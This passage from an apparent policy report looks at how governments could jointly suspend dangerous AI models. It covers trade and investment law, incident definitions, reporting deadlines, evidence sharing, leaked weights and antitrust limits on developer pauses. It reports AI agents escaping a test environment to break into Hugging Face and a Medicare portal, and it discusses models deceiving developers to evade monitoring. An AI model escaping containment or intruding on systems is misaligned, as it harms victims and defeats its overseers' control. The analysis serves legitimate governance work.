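The parties can press other states to join by making it expensive to stay outside. The Montreal Protocol did this by banning trade in ozone-destroying gases with countries outside it, unless they could show that they met its limits. Every UN member eventually joined, although funding for developing countries and cheap substitutes also helped.

For AI, the obvious thing to restrict is chips. The Dutch company ASML makes all the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures almost all of those chips. If their governments joined an agreement, they could deny non-members both the chips and the machines needed to make them. Yet of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only three would control chip exports. Only one would limit non-members' access to cloud computing, even though a company that could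 not buy chips might rent them abroad.

The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China for its own security reasons. These controls appear to have limits, since DeepSeek trained its V3 model of December 2024 on about 2,000 chips that Nvidia had designed to stay just within the American rules of the time. Chip controls can slow the training of new models, but they don't stop a country from running an existing open-weight model on chips it already has.

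### Whether a ban would break trade rules

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have promised not to ban exports or imports of goods, with some exceptions, and to treat one another equally. Refusing chips to WTO members outside an AI agreement would break both promises unless an exception applied. A hosted model is probably a service, and each member has made its own list of promises about services. In 2005, after Antigua challenged the American ban on online gambling, WTO judges held that a total ban counted as a quota of zero, which the United States had promised not to impose. Many members have made similar promises about computer services.

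A government would first rely on the exceptions for protecting human life and public order. The United States nearly won the gambling case this way, but lost because it had not shown that its restrictions on remote betting on horse races applied equally to American companies. A country that withdrew a foreign model and left an equally dangerous domestic one running could expect to lose too.

The security exception is harder to predict. It lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain situations, including war or another emergency in international relations. Russia used it to defend its restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia argued that no panel could review its decision, and the United States, although not a party to the dispute, largely agreed.

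The panel in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019) disagreed, and proceeded in four steps, as the extracts in Weiler, Arato and colleagues (2025), in *International Trade Law Through the Cases*, show:

1. It asked whether an emergency existed as a matter of fact. This could be an armed conflict, a latent one, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political or economic differences were not enough.
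2. It checked that Russia had acted during the emergency.
3. It let Russia define its own security interests in good faith, but held that a government must explain them in more detail the further the emergency is from war.
4. It asked only whether the measures were a plausible way of protecting those interests. Whether they were necessary was for Russia to decide.

Russia won its WTO case because the UN General Assembly had recognised an armed conflict with Ukraine. The ruling would help a government that blocked a model during a wave of AI attacks on its hospitals and power grid, because the panel counted maintaining public order among the security interests a government may protect. It would help much less with a precautionary ban on a model that came from a friendly country and had not yet harmed anyone. In December 2022 another WTO panel rejected the United States' claim that a worldwide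 glut of steel and aluminium was an emergency in international relations.

An order from the UN Security Council would give the strongest defence, because the same article protects action a member takes under its UN Charter obligations to maintain peace. An ordinary AI treaty would not have that effect. WTO members could instead grant a waiver, as they did in 2003 for governments that banned trade in rough diamonds with countries outside a scheme against conflict diamonds. They normally grant waivers by consensus, so a single large country outside the AI agreement could block one.

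A government that lost a WTO case might still face little immediate pressure to comply. Since December 2019, the WTO's appeal body has had too few members to hear cases, so a losing government can often stop a ruling from taking effect by appealing it. The United States did this after the steel decision.

### Claims by investors

A developer with a subsidiary or data centre abroad might, as a foreign investor, use an investment treaty to claim compensation from the host government before arbitrators. Only some agreements allow this. An American developer could bring a claim against South Korea under the two countries' trade agreement, but not against Australia, whose agreement with the United States has no such procedure.

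The most useful precedent for governments is Philip Morris's case against Uruguay under the country's investment treaty with Switzerland. Uruguay had required health warnings to cover 80% of each cigarette packet and allowed only one variety per brand, which forced the company to withdraw seven of its 13 products. According to IISD's *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2018), the arbitrators rejected every claim in 2016 and ordered the company to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's costs.

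The arbitrators found that Uruguay had not expropriated Philip Morris's business, for two reasons. The company could still sell cigarettes there, so it had not lost most of the value of its investment. Uruguay had also used its ordinary power to protect public health, in good faith, proportionately and without discrimination. On the separate claim of unfair treatment, two of the three arbitrators held that they should defer heavily to governments on public health. Gary Born, whom Philip Morris had appointed, dissented. He accepted that governments deserve considerable deference, but found the limit of one variety per brand arbitrary.

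A developer ordered to withdraw its only model might well lose most of its investment, so the government would have to rely on the second reason. An order against a model that had hacked into hospitals would probably qualify. An order that spared domestic developers, or that lasted long after the fault was fixed, would be much harder to defend.

Uruguay also had the support of scientific agreement and the WHO's tobacco convention, and the arbitrators relied on both. IISD doubts that a government would get the same deference where the evidence is less clear and no such treaty exists. Governments regulating AI currently have neither scientific agreement nor a comparable treaty to rely on. An agreement that set out common tests and grounds for suspension could give them some of the support that the tobacco convention gave Uruguay, even if it left each shutdown to national law.

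A developer cannot easily gain the protection of an investment treaty by reorganising once a dispute is foreseeable. Philip Morris reorganised its Australian business so that it could use an investment treaty to challenge Australia's tobacco rules, and arbitrators dismissed the case in 2015 as an abuse of rights. Its case against Uruguay took more than six years, and even a developer that won would normally receive only money. The parties to an AI agreement could remove most of the remaining risk by stating that a suspension the agreement requires does not breach the investment treaties between them.

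## Obstacles to acting together during an incident

Governments could still fail to act together when a model does something dangerous, even if they have a binding agreement and the laws to carry it out. They might first disagree about whether anything reportable has happened.

### What counts as an incident

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, but neither government's account of the agreement defines "incident". They could borrow a definition from the OECD, the EU or an American state, but those definitions lead to different conclusions about the July break-in at Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents escaped the test environment, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Roughly 95% ran an internal OpenAI research model and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Hundreds of the escaped agents attacked Hugging Face.

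The OECD's 2024 definition is the broadest. It defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly have led to such harm a "hazard". Because the definition covers development, events during a company's internal tests can count. The OECD's 2025 common reporting framework lists 29 details for a report, seven of them mandatory, but no company or government has to submit a report.

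The EU's AI Act requires developers to report only serious incidents. These involve a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in that the victim can repair probably doesn't qualify. The EU's voluntary code of practice for developers also covers serious cybersecurity breaches. But the act exempts unreleased models, so OpenAI could argue that it had to report, at most, what the few agents running GPT-5.6 Sol had done, and only if that model was already on the EU market.

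California's law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A state official could argue that the July agents did this, but OpenAI could reply that bypassing a network control is not deception.

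| | Must there be harm? | Does it cover unreleased models? | Was the Hugging Face break-in reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Not for a hazard | Yes | Yes, but reporting is voluntary |
| EU AI Act | Yes, and usually serious | No | Probably not for the research model |
| California | Yes, except for deception of the developer | Yes | Arguable |

An agreement could avoid most of this argument if it defined an incident by what the agent did. A party might have to report whenever a developer's agent defeated a security control and entered a computer system without the owner's permission, even if it caused no damage. That would cover the Hugging Face case and probably the Medicare portal case. It would also produce many reports of trivial intrusions, but officials can ignore a trivial report more easily than they can discover a serious incident that nobody reported.

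### Deadlines that start too late

The EU's code sets deadlines of two to 15 days for reporting an incident, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. These periods, like California's usual 15 days and New York's 72 hours, begin when the developer learns of an incident or has good reason to suspect one.

A shorter reporting deadline would help less than a duty to monitor what agents do outside the company's network. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's security staff first recorded the intrusion on 12 August, 54 days after the agent entered the portal, and the company emailed Australia on day 83. If California's deadline had applied from 12 August, Australia would have heard by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. Under New York's limit, it would have heard by 15 August, still 57 days after the agent entered the portal.

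Hugging Face, the victim, knew of the attack first and disclosed it four days before OpenAI traced it to its own models. If only developers had been required to report the attack, their reports would have given governments nothing that they could not already read in the news.

Victims should therefore be able to start the process too. The EU's main cybersecurity directive already requires many hospitals, power companies and other important organisations to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, and to say whether it could affect other countries. A national cybersecurity agency could pass these warnings through an AI incident channel. Developers would then have a few hours to check whether the traffic came from their systems.

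Speed matters most when an intrusion looks like an act of war. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that a deliberate attack was not underway.

### Why governments and companies withhold evidence

The agent's activity logs would be the most convincing assurance, but they are also among the hardest things to share. In the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) note that developers have commercial reasons to withhold information about what their systems can do and security reasons not to disclose vulnerabilities. A full log of a break-in shows which flaw the agent used and how, so anyone who obtains the log before the victim has fixed the flaw can repeat the attack.

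Intelligence agencies have a further reason for secrecy because they use such flaws themselves. The US National Security Agency knew of a weakness in Microsoft Windows and kept it for its own operations until somebody stole the tool that exploited it. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, but many organisations had not installed it when the WannaCry ransomware spread that May and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Since 2021, China has required makers of software and network equipment to tell its industry ministry about flaws in their products within two days. An American official might reasonably fear that details sent to Beijing would reach Chinese hackers, and a Chinese official could have the same fear about details sent to Washington.

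Governments could reduce this problem by sending information in two stages. The first message would contain only what the recipient needed to protect itself, such as the systems affected, the internet addresses involved, the times, and whether the agent was still running. The technical details would follow once the victim had a fix. Google's security researchers similarly give software makers 90 days, in normal cases, to fix a flaw before publishing its details.

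Sharing information in two stages would work better for warnings than for shutdowns. A government that must switch off a popular model will want to see the evidence first, and the bare facts in a first message may not persuade it. It might accept a stop of a few days based on those facts if its own experts could examine the full logs in that time.

### Dependence on the model

Stopping a model also harms people who have done nothing wrong. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries around the time Italy's privacy regulator had ChatGPT suspended in 2023. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose, so some people may have adapted by evading the ban.

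Hospitals cannot always adapt quickly when software they rely on stops working. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Hospitals cancelled operations, and many British family doctors could not open patients' records. If hospitals came to rely on one AI model in the same way, shutting it down without warning could do similar damage.

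The US order against Fable 5 in June 2026 was a mild test of this dependence. Anthropic had released the model only three days earlier, so few European companies can have built much on it. The order still strengthened some European lawmakers' calls for the EU to build its own AI.

This reaction will make a shutdown agreement harder to negotiate. Wilkinson and colleagues had already argued in March that worries about access to frontier technology had made middle powers less willing to accept strict rules. A government that fears losing a model is unlikely to give other countries more ways to take it away. It might agree if the same treaty gave it advance notice where possible, a say in the decision and a guaranteed way to regain access.

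Another difficulty is that a shutdown can weaken cyber defence, because the models best at breaking into computers are also good at finding flaws to repair. A hospital's security team loses access to the model, but a criminal with a copy of a similar one can keep using it. The Commerce Department partly acknowledged the problem when it let approved organisations resume using Mythos 5 before anyone else.

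Regulators could start with a narrower measure than a complete stop, such as ordering the developer to cut off the model's access to the internet and software tools. This would disable agents but let a doctor keep using the model to summarise notes. Regulators could also require important users to plan for losing the model, as EU law already requires banks to have plans for leaving the technology suppliers that support their critical functions. A hospital with a similar plan could switch to an older or rival model, if it had tested one beforehand.

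### Copies that nobody controls

An order to one developer also does nothing about copies held by others. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model. Within about a week, someone had posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove the files, but copies kept circulating.

When a developer itself publishes a model's weights, other companies can lawfully change them and run the modified model in another country. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Weeks later, the American company Perplexity published a modified version that answered questions censored in China. If Beijing had then ordered DeepSeek to withdraw R1, Perplexity could have kept distributing its version.

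Platforms can recognise a known model file by its digital fingerprint, but altering even one of the model's billions of numbers changes the fingerprint, so this method would miss modified versions. Investigators would have to compare how the models behave, which takes longer and gives less certain results.

Theft is the greater danger for closed models. In 2024, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from bribing employees to breaking into servers. A thief might take a model that its developer had considered too dangerous to release and that lacks the safeguards of a public version.

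A shutdown is still worth ordering when copies exist. Running hundreds of agents at once on a stolen model, as in the July attack, takes many chips, which most people would have to rent. Governments could therefore require cloud companies to look for the model and refuse to run it, and could warn likely victims about the flaws it exploits. If the model is small enough to run on a laptop, only the warning would help.

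### When rival developers agree to pause

Developers could stop their models together faster than governments could negotiate, but an agreement among rivals to slow down may be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements almost automatically, including those between competitors to limit output, and judge others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

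On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on developers to slow frontier AI development together, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed national class of customers. They argue that a coordinated slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable. They also claim that the law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

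*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to any company slowing down by itself. They also do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation (Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). American law generally protects such requests anyway.

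If AI companies agreed on how fast to develop their models and were sued under US antitrust law, a 1978 Supreme Court ruling would make the agreement hard to defend. In that case, the National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider whether that was true, because the Sherman Act does not allow the defence that competition itself is harmful.

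But the plaintiffs must first prove that an agreement existed. Four executives can publicly endorse the same idea without promising one another anything, and each could have decided separately that caution was wise. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November, in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, that the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case. That ruling does not settle whether the companies broke the law.

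Amodei had foreseen the risk and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. No waiver appears to have followed. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, made a similar complaint on behalf of smaller developers.

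Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, but it applies better to a long slowdown than to cooperation during an emergency. OpenAI said it needed no waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. American regulators have accepted since 2014 that companies can usually share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* says this policy covers information such as threat signatures and defensive measures, but does not settle whether competitors may coordinate release dates or the pace of development. Developers can probably warn one another about a dangerous flaw, but they take a much larger legal risk if they agree to stop their models until every developer has fixed it.

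The Justice Department is considering new guidance and has offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance, for example a letter in which the department states whether it would object to a particular plan. Such a letter would not stop customers from suing.

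An informal request from the White House would not protect the companies either. In 1940, oil companies accused of propping up petrol prices told the Supreme Court that federal officials had known about and approved their scheme. The Court held that this gave them no immunity.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 may offer a better route. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defence, which the act defines to include protecting critical infrastructure, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Nobody appears to have tested whether a joint pause in AI development would qualify. Setting up an agreement takes weeks, so the government would have to prepare one before an incident.

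European competition law carries a similar risk. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. AI developers would argue that their agreement, unlike the carmakers', made the public safer, but they would have to prove it.

A shutdown order avoids most of these problems. If a government orders each developer to suspend a model, each is obeying the law and none needs a promise from its rivals. According to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*, four American nonprofits sued five companies in a San Francisco court in November, seeking an order that would prohibit the companies from developing or deploying new models. The defendants include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which are also among the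 companies accused of illegally agreeing to slow down.

### What governments want

At the Shenzhen summit in November, Donald Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reported, but he also said of the technology, "we have to watch it". His administration supports the incident channel, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said he expects the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

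These positions are compatible, because a channel gives nobody authority over American companies. Trump has also called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, so he is unlikely to accept a duty to stop models because of a predicted catastrophe. Congress may become more sympathetic after the Democrats take over in January. Yassamin Ansari, a House Democrat, wants Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development, but Trump could veto such a bill.

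China also supports talks, and Xi Jinping has called for joint work on AI risks, but its state media rejected the American companies' slowdown plan. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes China Daily describing the plan as a club "whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". The newspaper had some reason for suspicion, since Amodei also wrote in his essay that he wanted to slow China's progress and widen the American lead. A Chinese official would need to know that American developers would stop before asking Chinese developers to do the same.

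American restrictions on chip sales to China make it harder for the two countries to build trust. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that they might start with an easier subject, such as farm trade (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

The EU has the strongest legal power to withdraw a model, but its members also want AI companies of their own. France and Germany lobbied in 2023 to weaken the AI Act's rules for the most general models. In 2026 Germany signed the Call for Control and France presented the Paris Declaration. Neither text required them to stop a domestic developer, so they have not yet had to choose between controlling AI and building their own AI companies.

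Wilkinson and colleagues found that many developing countries depend on American or Chinese technology and put access to it ahead of regulation. These countries still have good reason to want early warnings, because an agent could attack their networks too and they have fewer people to repair the damage. A promise of technical help during an incident would probably appeal to them more than a vote on which models to stop.

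### Whether it will take a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that rapid progress may be possible only when the consequences of inaction become too serious to ignore. They argue that a crisis can briefly weaken the governments and companies that would normally block an agreement. They do not claim that crises reliably produce good rules, and they treat the disjointed response to Covid-19 as a warning.

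In the summer of 2026, the Call for Control, the US–China channel and the Paris Declaration all followed the two OpenAI incidents, but none obliges a government to stop a model. Washington and Beijing had agreed in May, before either incident, to hold their AI dialogue, so the incidents might explain the channel but not the decision to hold the dialogue.

Wilkinson and colleagues could fairly answer that a breach in which nobody was hurt is not the kind of crisis they mean. But that makes their claim difficult to disprove, because any incident that produces no treaty can be called too small. The summer's events do show that alarming incidents can prompt quick government statements even when nobody is hurt.

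Even a catastrophe might not produce a duty to shut anything down. The convention that followed Chernobyl covers only warnings. The plant's three undamaged reactors were running again by the end of 1987, and the last closed in December 2000, after Western governments had promised Ukraine money to help with the closure. The standard on failing banks that followed the 2008 financial crisis is soft law. Governments negotiated for more than three years before adopting a pandemic agreement in May 2025, and they left its rules on sharing dangerous germs and the resulting vaccines to an annex.

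Chatham House argues that crises usually activate existing mechanisms instead of creating new ones, so an AI crisis would probably speed up whatever governments had already prepared. After Chernobyl, diplomats could work from the International Atomic Energy Agency's existing guidelines. The equivalent for AI would be a draft protocol that defined an incident, named the officials at each end of the channel and set a time limit for a first emergency stop. American and Chinese officials could start writing one in their dialogue before either government agreed to be bound by it.
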